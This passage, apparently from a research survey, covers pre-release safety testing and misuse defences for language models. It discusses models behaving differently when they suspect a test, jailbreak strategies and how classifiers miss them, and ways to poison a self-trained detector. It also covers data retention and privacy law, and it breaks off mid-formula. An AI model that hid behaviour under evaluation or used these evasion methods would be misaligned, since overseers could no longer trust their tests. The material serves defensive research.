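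Changes in users' messages mattered less across these releases, but that may not always be true, because none of these releases brought the kind of new ability that attracts new users with new aims. In the median category, misbehaviour rates varied more from week to week within a single deployment than from one model to the next, although changes to the system prompt may explain part of that. Recent messages are probably the best guide. OpenAI also tried older public conversations, which gave larger errors.

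OpenAI has since changed how it reports the results. Its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) compares a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, so that flaws common to both tend to cancel. A simulation of GPT-5.5 came within a median factor of 1.2 of that model's real rates. One of the method's main attractions is that forecasts can be checked later, but the software had changed so much that OpenAI couldn't fairly check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5 two months earlier.

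### Whether models notice the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. OpenAI acknowledges that this has already affected the results of some alignment tests. To check whether GPT-5.2 recognised tests, Williams and colleagues had a separate copy of the model read each transcript and judge whether it came from a test. They also ran two monitors over the chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. One flagged statements that the model was being tested for alignment, and the other flagged any reasoning about how it would be graded or overseen, which OpenAI calls metagaming.

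| Measure | Real use | Simulation | Purpose-built tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript judged to be a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Model states that it is being tested | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests) |
| Model reasons about grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The judge relied mostly on obvious format clues, such as exam-style questions. Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. A reply to the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that simulation scored slightly lower than real use because a simple replay has fewer unexpected tool failures and file changes, which also make models suspect they are being tested.

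The purpose-built tests in this comparison covered scheming, cheating on tasks, coding, mathematics and similar subjects. They didn't include Challenging Prompts, which also come from real conversations, and OpenAI says that its tests drawn from production traffic don't have this problem. The realism therefore probably comes from using real conversations, whether they are chosen at random or by hand. That is a reason to build a misuse test by editing a real conversation rather than inventing one.

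Suspicion of being tested is more common when the model acts as an agent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes replaying 54,218 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mixture of models. OpenAI puts more weight on the finding that a judge model picked the simulated session as the real one 42.6% of the time. However, the judge read finished transcripts, so its difficulty in telling them apart doesn't establish what Astra suspected while it worked. It is more reassuring that Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol on the tasks where neither model voiced any suspicion, though the models may have suspected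 a test without saying so.

Apollo Research, an outside firm that tested Astra for deception and sabotage, found that Astra voiced suspicion in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Given these rates and the short testing time, Apollo concluded that seeing little misbehaviour was not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

### Events too rare to sample

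Random sampling has a limit that better software won't remove. Suppose a behaviour occurs in a share *p* of replies, and the sampled replies are independent of one another. The probability that *n* replies contain no example is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, this must be no more than 0.05, so

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*.

For a behaviour that occurs in 0.003% of replies, or 3 in 100,000, the answer is about 100,000 replies.

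However, an audit can easily overlook a behaviour that appears only once. Williams and colleagues assumed that theirs would reliably notice a new behaviour only if it appeared at least ten times. They also allowed for up to ten new behaviours at once, while keeping the chance of missing any of them to 5%. With about 700,000 replies from GPT-5.4, the lowest rate they could count on detecting was 0.00286%, or roughly 3 in 100,000, at which the sample would contain 20 examples on average. Reliably discovering a behaviour at that rate therefore took seven times as many replies as seeing it once would.

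Measuring a rate takes even more replies. The relative standard error of a count *K* is about 1/√*K*, so estimating the rate to within 20% with 95% confidence takes about 96 examples of the behavior. If the behavior occurs in 0.003% of replies, finding that many takes about 3.2 million replies.

OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, a test would need to sample 30 million to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A sample of one million would have less than a 10% chance of including it, so a clean result would not be reassuring if the failure were substantial help with a biological weapon.

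Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily where failures are likely, then correcting for the oversampling. Suppose a filter that takes little compute picks out one conversation in every thousand, and these contain 80% of the failures that occur once in ten million. The failure rate within the filtered group is then 8 in 100,000, so sampling about 37,500 replies would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Multiplying the group's failure rate by its share of traffic gives its contribution to the overall rate. The 20% of failures that the filter misses would still almost never be seen. OpenAI has a method of this general kind, LASER, which combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to find the conversations most worth evaluating.

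### Where organised misuse fits

Most of the study's 20 categories describe a model failing in ordinary use. These include all nine conduct categories and some content categories, such as encouraging emotional dependence or reinforcing a user's delusions. Other categories, including violent and non-violent wrongdoing, cover requests a criminal might make. But the grader labelled one reply at a time, and a single reply doesn't show whether the request came from a fraud ring or one curious person. The study's accuracy figures therefore don't apply to organised misuse.

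The arithmetic doesn't apply either, because it assumes independent examples. A large random sample taken while the dating-app studio was active might include hundreds of its messages, but these would all come from one operator, and the rate would change suddenly if that operator left. A simulation that regenerates one reply to an old message also can't show what an operator would try after a refusal, or which new operators a more capable model would attract.

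Hand-picked cases are better for testing whether a new model resists a known form of misuse, while random samples are better for estimating how often it goes wrong in everyday conversation. Neither shows how often organised misuse will succeed after release.

Random samples could still help measure how often safeguards refuse harmless requests, a part of misuse testing that the study didn't cover. OpenAI says simulation could estimate any property of a model in use. Wrongful refusals are common enough to count in a random sample. At the quiz chatbot's false positive rate of 0.8%, about 12,000 harmless conversations would be enough to estimate the rate to within 20%.

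## How does observed misuse become training data?

When an observed attack gets past a safeguard, the developer can train on that attack to fix the weakness. It makes sense to start with the safety classifier, because the developer can update it much sooner than the model it protects. Anthropic can also adjust a deployed model's system prompt, which requires no training. Training a classifier works best with thousands of varied examples, however, and investigators may have found only one.

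### From one attack to a thousand variants

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, proposed having a language model write the missing examples. Outsiders had broken many fixed defences within hours of their release, so the team asked whether a developer could instead block a whole class of jailbreaks soon after seeing the first one. Their most successful method has five steps:

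1. The developer collects one or a few successful examples of each attack strategy.
2. A language model summarises how an example works, then writes a new jailbreak that applies the same strategy to a different harmful request. It makes about 1,000 attempts per strategy. This is the proliferation step.
3. The developer adds an equal number of harmless prompts. Peng and colleagues took theirs from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT.
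4. The developer fine-tunes an input classifier on the combined set of 10,000 to 12,000 prompts. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, and an input classifier reads the user's prompt before the main model answers.
5. The developer resets the classifier's threshold, the score above which it blocks a prompt, so that the system refuses about as many prompts as before.

Without the last step, a drop in attack success might mean only that the classifier was blocking more prompts of every kind. If attack success falls while refusals of ordinary prompts stay steady, the classifier has learned to tell those prompts from attacks.

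The team tested the method with six attack strategies on three models: GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The strategies included gradual escalation over several turns, encoded requests, and prompts that an attacking model refines by trial and error. The team also tested an altered version of each strategy that was left out of the classifier's training data, such as encoded requests that used a different code. Given one example of each strategy, the fine-tuned classifier cut attack success more than 240-fold on the original strategies and more than 15-fold on the altered versions.

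A cheaper method, in which a model writes text-matching patterns to filter out the attacks, also worked well against the original strategies, with a reduction of more than 15-fold. It was much less effective against the altered versions. An attacker can often evade a pattern by rephrasing.

Much of the improvement came from proliferation. When the team trained the classifier on only the observed jailbreaks, repeated to match the size of the full set of variants, attacks succeeded 12% of the time across both test sets. Training on the variants reduced that to about 1.3%. Since the amount of training was the same, the classifier benefited from the variety. The choice of model to write the variants mattered less. Attack success fell by about 40% from the weakest model to the strongest, though not steadily.

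Some variants were failures. One kept the exploit but replaced the request for a weapon with a request for a device to warn a community of emergencies. If a developer labels such prompts as harmful without checking them, the classifier may learn to block harmless requests.

The measurement of refusals is the weaker part of the study. Refusals of harmless prompts rose only slightly, but those prompts came from a version of WildChat already filtered for inappropriate content, so few of them would have resembled an attack. Peng and colleagues also suspect that the classifier did well partly because it had learned what WildChat prompts look like. The result is weak evidence of how often a novelist or a security engineer would be refused when their ordinary work looks suspicious.

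### Noticing the attack

Rapid response can't begin until someone notices an attack. Peng and colleagues assume that a developer can recognise harmful replies after sending them, even if checking every reply beforehand would be too slow or expensive. They acknowledge that rapid response may be inadequate where a single reply can cause serious harm, because the developer acts only after the first attack has succeeded. It suits misuse that takes many exchanges, which gives the developer time to act.

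*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic uses Claude to detect misuse after the fact. After each reply, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to state whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should look. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. Since June 2026 it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed, and it has helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers.

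These percentages don't count attacks that both systems miss. A 1% false positive rate also produces many false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose 100 of a million conversations are harmful. At these rates, self-assessment would flag 78 of them along with about 10,000 harmless ones, so more than 99% of the flags would be wrong. If a developer labeled every flagged conversation as an attack and trained a classifier on them, it would mostly teach the classifier to block harmless conversations. The priority scores help because reviewers can start with the most serious cases.

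Another approach is to detect prompts unlike anything in the classifier's training data. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) found that existing classifiers such as Llama Guard stopped as few as 12% of unfamiliar kinds of jailbreak. Its own system treats unfamiliar prompts as possible jailbreaks and trains on them, and it blocked all the test attacks within a median of two updates. This method works only if the attack looks unusual. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried it on traffic from customers of the Chinese technology company Sangfor, and two kinds of misinformation never triggered it because the messages read like ordinary text.

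Sangfor finds such cases mainly through its customers, like a bank that notices requests for help with gambling. Its software also measures how much each conversation differs in meaning from the ten most similar training examples, then groups the conversations that differ most. Once a group reaches 30 conversations, staff review it and decide whether it is a new kind of harm or a harmless change in what people ask about. A rare attack might never form a group that large.

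### Keeping up as attacks change

A single update also becomes outdated, as Piet and colleagues found when their fixed detector's miss rate rose. Paying people to label every new prompt would prevent this but cost far too much, so the team tried letting the detector label its own training data.

People labelled only the first month of prompts. Each week after that, the current detector labelled the new prompts, and the team trained a new detector on everything collected so far, treating those labels as correct. Over the remaining nine months, a detector that was never updated missed about 4% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Weekly retraining reduced the miss rate to 0.3%, the same as retraining with human labels.

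According to Piet and colleagues, the detector could improve by learning from its own answers because jailbreaks changed slowly. Most new jailbreaks resembled earlier ones closely enough for the current detector to label them correctly, and each retraining then extended what it could recognise.

Retraining a detector on its own labels helps little if the detector is inaccurate to begin with. When people labelled only the first week of data and the detector then retrained monthly on its own labels, it missed 4.4% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 0.3%, compared with 4.5% without retraining. Under the same conditions, retraining on human labels kept the miss rate at 0.2%, so the problem was errors in the detector's labels.

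Self-training also fails when an attack is new. The team tested the self-trained detector on two kinds of automated attack that were absent from the data, counting only the prompts that had obtained harmful replies. It caught 10% of one kind and 14% of the other. Since it would have labelled the rest as harmless, further retraining could have taught it to let them through.

For this reason Piet and colleagues built a separate monitor that doesn't depend on what an attack looks like. It starts with prompts that drew a harmful reply and uses a language model to separate the exploit from the payload, which is the harmful request itself. It then combines the exploit with ten other harmful requests, each for a different kind of harm, and sends them to a small model. If the replies contain at least five kinds of harm, the monitor treats the exploit as a universal jailbreak. Of the two new kinds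 of attack, it caught 51% of one and 79% of the other. On the main data it found 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had worked, with a false positive rate of 1%. The monitor makes too many errors for automatic retraining, so the team recommends showing what it flags to analysts, who can add confirmed attacks to the training set.

These results come from favourable conditions. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks were repeated uses of just 76 exploits from one website. The study covered only human-written universal jailbreaks that fit in one message, and it assumed that attackers don't adapt to the detector. An attacker who knew that a detector was trained on its own labels could try to corrupt it by sending prompts it would mislabel.

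### Updates in production

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) covers the company's defences against misuse for chemical, biological and similar weapons. It describes a trial of proliferation on about 16,000 prompts from human red teamers. The company split the prompts by date and trained a classifier on variants of the earlier half. The attack success rate on the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%.

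Making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, but deploying it could take days. Anthropic expected most quick fixes to take one to ten days, and fixes for attacks that exposed a fundamental weakness to take weeks or months. Once a classifier can train in under an hour, the remaining delay comes from finding the attack and from checking and releasing the fix.

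The update also raised the false positive rate on the biology questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought that more examples of harmless advanced biology would probably fix this.

Ming and colleagues provide evidence that harmless examples of this kind help. Since April 2026, Sangfor has used their system to update a small commercial classifier that screens its customers' AI traffic. Staff first confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples. For a new jailbreak technique, language models extract the rules it uses to disguise a request, then apply them to both harmful and harmless requests, so the classifier can't succeed just by recognising the disguise. For a new kind of harm, every harmless example covers the same subject as the harmful ones. For instance, if a harmful example asks for help with gambling, a harmless one might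 ask for advice on avoiding it.

Each round produces about 4,000 examples, which another model checks for wrong labels. The system then tests the current classifier on them and keeps every example the classifier gets wrong or is unsure about, plus a sample of the easy ones. This corrects the classifier whether it blocks too little or too much. The original classifier let most gambling requests through but blocked two thirds of harmless role-play requests. The table gives percentage error rates before and after training. Anthropic's figures come from two different sets of prompts, so only the changes are comparable.

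| Update | Attacks getting through, before | After | Harmless requests blocked, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, red-team attacks | 11 | 0.5 | 17.9 | 21.5 |
| Sangfor, gambling | 57.4 | 1.1 | 17.8 | 1.5 |
| Sangfor, role-play jailbreaks | 2.6 | 2.3 | 66.9 | 1.7 |

Sangfor's test prompts came mostly from real traffic, but the classifier also did well on three sets of attacks that the team reproduced from academic papers, so its performance wasn't limited to the kinds of prompts Sangfor's own customers send. Every round retrains the classifier from scratch on all the examples kept so far, so that it still detects earlier threats. After six rounds, its scores on six general safety tests had changed by −0.2 to +3 points out of 100.

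A round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours when people did the work. In its first two months the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language that the models writing the examples handled poorly. The system handles only single requests and replies, so it couldn't learn to recognise the dating-app operation, whose harm showed only across many conversations. Ming and colleagues kept the human check at the start to make it harder for an attacker to slip misleading examples into the training data.

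Harmless counterparts help less when attackers and honest users ask for the same thing. For example, Anthropic said that the technique Amazon's researchers reported in June 2026 only got Fable 5 to do routine defensive work of a kind that the classifiers block as a precaution. Within three weeks, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. It also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more. When it blocked a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead.

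The 99% figure measures success against one known technique, so it doesn't show how the classifier would handle a new one. The extra false positives are unsurprising, because a programmer looking for bugs to fix may send the same code and question as someone planning to exploit them. Training on the text can't separate identical prompts, so the developer has to decide whether to block both or use other information, such as who the customer is.

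### Starting from written rules

A developer can also start with a description of what to block, as Anthropic does for its Constitutional Classifiers. Each classifier's training examples are based on written rules called a "constitution". To change the classifier's behavior, staff revise the constitution, make new examples and retrain the classifier.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes such a revision. The company had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, so that people could use the model for other subjects while staff continued working on a more precise classifier. Over several weeks, they rewrote the constitution to set out harmless uses in detail, such as interpreting laboratory results or learning biology at school. They consulted experts inside and outside the company, developed new training data from the revised rules and retrained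 the classifier. They then checked that it still generally blocked harmful content and research that could serve both medicine and weapons.

In Anthropic's tests, the number of biology requests diverted to a less capable model fell by about 85%. This was partly because Anthropic decided to permit more and partly because the classifier had become better at telling harmless questions from risky ones, but the figure doesn't separate the two effects. Anthropic also didn't publish a comparison of how many harmful requests the old and new classifiers missed. Professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked.

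Training a classifier from written rules takes much less user data. An investigator who has studied the dating-app case could write one rule against instructing a model to pass as human to paying customers, and another allowing companion apps that are openly artificial. A model could then generate thousands of training examples from those two rules. None of the customers' messages would enter the training data, so the classifier couldn't memorise them. Real traffic would still be useful for testing the classifier.

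A rule can specify a payload, such as a biological topic to block, but it can't easily describe an exploit, such as unusual wording that causes a classifier to miss a forbidden request. Proliferation starts from that wording, so the two methods complement each other. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards used both.

A developer can also reduce overblocking in later releases. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early use, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. The figures count all blocked requests, so they don't show how many of the earlier blocks were mistakes.

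### Keeping variants of one attack together

Proliferation makes it easy to test a classifier badly. Suppose the quiz company has found ten different tricks for extracting answers, and a model writes 100 variants of each. The company shuffles the 1,000 prompts, trains a classifier on 800 and tests it on the other 200. About 80 variants of each trick end up in training and about 20 in the test. The classifier blocks 196 of the 200 test prompts, or 98%.

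The company then repeats the test but keeps each trick's variants together. It trains the classifier on all 800 variants of eight tricks and tests it on the 200 variants of the other two. The classifier blocks only 24 of the 200, or 12%, which is in line with Piet and colleagues' detector on unfamiliar attacks. This second test measures how well the classifier handles new tricks, while the first measured how well it recognises tricks it has already learned.

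Which figure the company needs depends on what attackers do next. If a share *q* of future attempts uses new tricks, and the classifier blocks a share *s* of familiar attempts and *u* of new ones, the overall share it blocks is

(1 − *q*)*s* + *qu*.

With *q* = 0.3, *s* = 0.98 and *u* = 0.12, this is about 72%. A company that had run only the shuffled test would expect 98%.

Two tricks are too few for a reliable estimate of *u*, even with 200 prompts, because variants of one trick tend to succeed or fail together. The company can get a better estimate by training five classifiers, each with a different pair of tricks held out, so that every trick is tested once as an unfamiliar one. Large published test sets can have the same problem. In one of Anthropic's 2025 tests, its classifiers blocked 99.7% of 10,000 prompts, but Anthropic had made those prompts by applying known jailbreak methods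 to just 25 biology questions.

How far the test attacks must differ from the training attacks is a matter of judgement. In Peng and colleagues' study, the reduction of more than 240-fold applies to familiar strategies with new requests, and the reduction of more than 15-fold applies to altered versions of those strategies. Neither figure applies to strategies that are entirely new to the classifier. Anthropic's split by date resembles real use, since a developer always trains on past attacks and faces later ones. But a red teamer who found a promising method in the first half may well have kept using it in the second, so the attacks behind the fall to 0.53% probably include many repeated methods.

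Like exploits, payloads (the harmful requests) should differ between the training and test sets. Otherwise, the classifier may recognise the request and ignore the exploit. Peng and colleagues used different AdvBench requests for each set, but Golchin and Wetter found many near-duplicates in AdvBench, so some test requests may have closely matched training ones. Piet and colleagues added a different payload to each jailbreak that lacked one.

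It is safest to assign each observed case to training or testing before anyone writes variants of it. Everything derived from the case, including harmless examples that closely resemble it, then stays in the same set. Two users may have copied the same jailbreak from a forum, so the team should look for matching exploits before dividing the cases. Sangfor applies part of this rule by keeping the 30 or more examples that start each round out of its test sets. A case reserved for testing must also stay out of the prompts used for proliferation, because a model prompted with it can reproduce its technique in the training data without copying its wording.

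## Which private conversations may be used, and in what form?

A team can assign a case to training or testing only if the company still holds the conversation and is allowed to use it. Retention periods, users' settings, business contracts and data-protection law each exclude some conversations.

### What developers keep

Retention depends mostly on which product someone used and whether a classifier flagged the conversation. On Claude's consumer plans, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, Anthropic erases a deleted chat from its systems within 30 days, but it may keep a flagged one for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. If the user allows training, it may also keep a copy for up to five years with names, account links and other identifying details removed. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* sets the same limits for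 flagged business traffic.

OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* gives no fixed retention period for flagged chats. OpenAI deletes a chat within 30 days of the user's request unless it needs the chat for security or legal reasons, or has already de-identified it and cut its link to the account. Google keeps a chat that a human reviewer has read for up to three years, even if the user deletes it, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API traffic for up to 30 days, while Google's *Abuse monitoring* specifies 55 days.

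| Traffic | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary consumer chat | Until deleted, plus up to 30 days | Until deleted, plus up to 30 days | 18 months unless the user changes it |
| Flagged or reviewed chat | Up to 2 years | As long as security or law requires | Up to 3 years if a person reviewed it |
| Temporary chat | Up to 30 days on business accounts | Up to 30 days | 72 hours |
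| Business chat | Until deleted, plus up to 30 days | Depends on the workspace's policy | Set by the administrator |
| API | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | 55 days |

These retention periods favour misuse that a developer can already detect. A flagged API conversation can stay in Anthropic's systems for two years, but one that every classifier missed is normally deleted within a month. If Anthropic builds a better classifier in December, it can't search September's API traffic for misuse the old one missed. Short retention also makes a test case harder to review after six months, because the original conversation may no longer exist.

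### What users agreed to

Until 2025, Anthropic trained on consumer chats only if users had switched the setting on. Wheeler (2025) reported in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* that Anthropic now uses the chats unless users switch the setting off. According to Anthropic (2025), existing users had until 8 October 2025 to decide, and after that they had to choose in order to keep using Claude.

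Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* allows the company to analyse flagged conversations and train its safeguards team's models on them, even if the user has opted out of model training. This is the clearest permission any of the three companies gives for the work described here. The policy is less clear for flagged incognito chats. Anthropic promises not to use incognito chats to improve Claude, but a safety classifier is arguably a different product.

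OpenAI also trains on consumer chats unless the user opts out, as its *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains. Authorised staff can still read an opted-out user's chats to investigate abuse, which OpenAI lists as a separate reason for access. Google likewise uses chats to protect its users and the public, with help from human reviewers, even when someone has turned off the setting that lets it use their chats to improve its models.

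### What business contracts exclude

The default is the opposite for business customers. OpenAI hasn't trained on API data since March 2023 unless the customer opts in, and Anthropic may anonymise an organisation's data for research only if the contract permits it. The free tier of Google's Gemini API is an exception. Under the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, reviewers may read and annotate what people send, after Google has disconnected it from their accounts.

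Contracts written about training and monitoring don't clearly cover testing. For other companies' models that it designates "Advanced AI", Google Cloud logs every prompt and response for up to 30 days, solely to monitor abuse, and promises not to train on them. A developer that replays a customer's old conversation through a new model to test it is neither training on the conversation nor monitoring that customer. A contract that explicitly addressed testing would make clear whether this use is allowed.

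Some customers go further and buy zero data retention, which means the developer keeps no prompts or replies after processing a request. OpenAI can suspend this arrangement for a particular customer and model when it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It must notify the customer in writing, and may then keep and read the content its classifiers flag.

### What the exclusions hide

For OpenAI's deployment simulations, Williams and colleagues used only chats from people who allow OpenAI to improve its models with their data. They excluded Temporary Chats, employees' conversations, and traffic from ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and the coding agent Codex. They also dropped conversations with attached files, which their software couldn't process. They acknowledge that their rates best represent the remaining traffic.

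The missing traffic probably contains much of the organised misuse. The dating-app studio worked at a scale that requires software connected to an API rather than a person typing into a chat window. Someone building malware would probably use a coding agent. Forged invoices and stolen documents arrive as attachments, and a person worried about getting caught can choose a temporary chat or opt out of training. Enterprise traffic can also contain misuse, because criminals steal business customers' credentials.

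If a share *e* of all traffic is excluded, the overall misuse rate is

*r* = (1 − *e*)*r*<sub>in</sub> + *e* *r*<sub>out</sub>,

where *r*<sub>in</sub> is the rate in the included traffic and *r*<sub>out</sub> the rate in the rest. Suppose that 30% of traffic is excluded, and that misuse occurs 5 times per 100,000 replies in the included part and 50 times in the excluded part. The overall rate is 18.5 per 100,000, nearly four times what the included traffic suggests. Sampling more of the included traffic would only make the wrong figure more precise.

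### Thirty days for Claude Fable 5

Anthropic decided that zero retention was too risky for its most capable models. Since 9 June 2026 it has kept prompts and outputs from Claude Fable 5 and related models for 30 days on every platform that offers them. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the change affects organisations that previously had zero retention, since Anthropic already kept everyone else's data. Before using such a model on Amazon's Bedrock service, customers must agree that AWS may retain their data and share it with the model's provider.

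Anthropic stores conversations because some attacks become visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping that one works, or spread a spying or extortion campaign over many sessions. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. When an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and a log that they can't alter records each access.

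Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) concedes that the policy "carries real costs for us with customers" but argues that it lets the company research and mitigate jailbreaks. In August, Anthropic's risk report acknowledged that the policy posed "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

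OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across a customer's interactions while the content stays on the customer's infrastructure. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of a risk. Its staff can't read the content, even after the systems flag it, unless the customer chooses to share it.

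Anthropic has since moved in the same direction. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system, designed with more than 100 customers, that can keep monitoring data in the customer's cloud account and send flags directly to their staff. Many of these customers work under rules about who may see legal, financial or medical records. *Covered Models* describes 30-day retention as the default, but Anthropic is temporarily offering eligible customers zero retention, including on Fable 5.2, while the new system rolls out.

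Such systems may detect misuse well and still produce no test cases, because a signal that an account showed severe cyber risk contains neither the exploit nor the conversation around it. The developer can ban the account, but to learn how the attack worked it has to ask the customer, who may be the attacker or may have promised its own clients confidentiality. Anthropic lost some customers' goodwill with its original policy, but the policy gave it access to evidence that mostly stays with customers under the newer design.

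### What European law permits

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a legal basis for each use of personal data, even if its own terms allow that use. Google relies on "legitimate interests" for much of its safety work, including updating its safety classifiers. To use this basis, a company must show that it has a lawful interest, that it needs the data to pursue it, and that the affected people's rights don't outweigh that interest. The second condition is the hardest to meet here, because the company doesn't need a real conversation if an invented one would test the model equally well.

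The regulation also lets a company that collected a chat to answer a question reuse it for another purpose only if the new purpose is compatible with the original one or has its own justification, such as consent. Compatibility depends partly on how closely the purposes are connected, how sensitive the data is, how the reuse could affect the person and what safeguards apply. Using the chat in a restricted test of the same chatbot would be more likely to count as compatible than publishing it in a public benchmark.

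Consent from an account holder doesn't cover everyone in the conversation. The dating-app studio accepted Anthropic's terms, but its customers didn't, and some of them had mentioned a serious illness. The GDPR requires a justification beyond legitimate interest for using health data. It also restricts the use of data about criminal offences, and British law extends this to alleged offences. A label such as "attempted fraud" attached to an identifiable user may therefore be more sensitive than the text it describes.

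People can ask a company to erase their data, though the GDPR has exceptions, including one for some research. Deleting a chat from a database is simple, but erasure is harder once parts of the chat have been turned into a test or used to train a model. Anthropic stops using a deleted chat for future training but doesn't remove it from models it has already trained. OpenAI's deletion rule exempts chats it has already de-identified, and OpenAI (2026) promises not to re-identify such data unless the law requires it.

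A derived test case is still personal data if someone could identify the user by means they are reasonably likely to use. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that data with names replaced by codes can be personal for one holder and not for another. A developer that keeps a file linking each test to its original conversation can identify the user, so for that developer the test remains personal data. For an outside laboratory that receives only the test and has no realistic way to trace it, the test may not be personal data. The linking file has a practical use, but deleting it once the case has been checked would strengthen the argument that the test is anonymous.

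### Removing identifiers

OpenAI automatically removed account links and identifying details from the conversations in its simulation study before anyone used them. Such software can miss details. If it catches 99% of identifying details and a conversation has ten, the chance that it catches them all is 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or about 90%. About one such conversation in ten would still contain a name, an address or something similar.

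A conversation may still identify the user even after every name is removed. Suppose a pharmacist asks a chatbot how thieves forge prescriptions because she wants to train her staff. A classifier flags the question by mistake, and the developer wants to keep it as a harmless example that closely resembles a real attack. Software removes her name, her employer and her town, but the conversation still shows that she works nights in a pharmacy, has used a wheelchair since a ferry accident and coaches a rowing team.

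Imagine that her region has 500,000 adults. If one in 1,000 is a pharmacist, that leaves 500 people. If one in 200 uses a wheelchair and one in 100 coaches rowing, the expected number who fit all three descriptions by chance is

500,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/200 × 1/100 = 0.025.

The calculation assumes that these traits are independent, but it shows why a match would almost certainly be her. A newspaper report about the accident could supply her name.

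Language models make this kind of search easy. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) had models match pseudonymous online profiles to real people. In the best results, the models found up to 68% of the matches, and 90% of the people they named were correct. A developer should therefore assume that anyone who obtains a leaked test can search for its details automatically. The pharmacist's test needs only her profession and her reason for asking, so the developer can remove the wheelchair, the accident and the rowing team.

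### Grouping conversations

Another option is to keep no individual conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe Anthropic's system for this in *Clio*. A model first summarises each conversation, with instructions to leave out personal details. Software groups summaries with similar meanings, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Clio discards groups that contain too few accounts or conversations, and a model then checks the remaining descriptions for private information. An analyst might see how often people ask for help with fake product reviews, without reading anyone's messages.

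Clio has also helped find misuse, including a network of accounts that used similar prompts to write spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. Groups like this are good starting points for invented tests because they show which subjects and methods are common.

The minimum group size protects people only if the accounts in a group belong to different people. One operator with fifty accounts can fill a group alone, and an attacker could create accounts with conversations that resemble a target's to bring the target's group up to the minimum. A model may also include a private detail in its summary. For building tests, the larger problem is that a new attack by one person never forms a group. Lowering the minimum would reveal the attack sooner but also expose more people whose conversations are unusual but innocent.

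### Rewriting the case

A synthetic rewrite can preserve an attack that appears in only one conversation, whereas a minimum group size would hide it. But the writer, whether a person or a model, may copy more of the original conversation than the attack requires. For example, if a pharmacist mentioned a ferry accident she was in, a model told to invent a different pharmacist might change her town but keep the accident.

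A team can measure how easily its rewritten cases can be matched to the original conversations. It could show a reviewer the rewritten background of a case along with 50 original conversations about similar subjects, including the source, and ask which one it came from. A reviewer guessing at random would be right 2% of the time. If reviewers do much better over many cases, the rewrites still carry details of the originals. The team should leave the exploit out of this comparison, since a useful safety test may have to keep its exact wording. A distinctive exploit is therefore still a risk, because someone could trace it to a user who posted the same text on a forum under their own name.

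### Differential privacy

The methods above depend on someone guessing which details are identifying. Differential privacy, which Dwork, McSherry and colleagues introduced in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2006), instead limits how much any one person's data can change a published result. Let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data. A randomised procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

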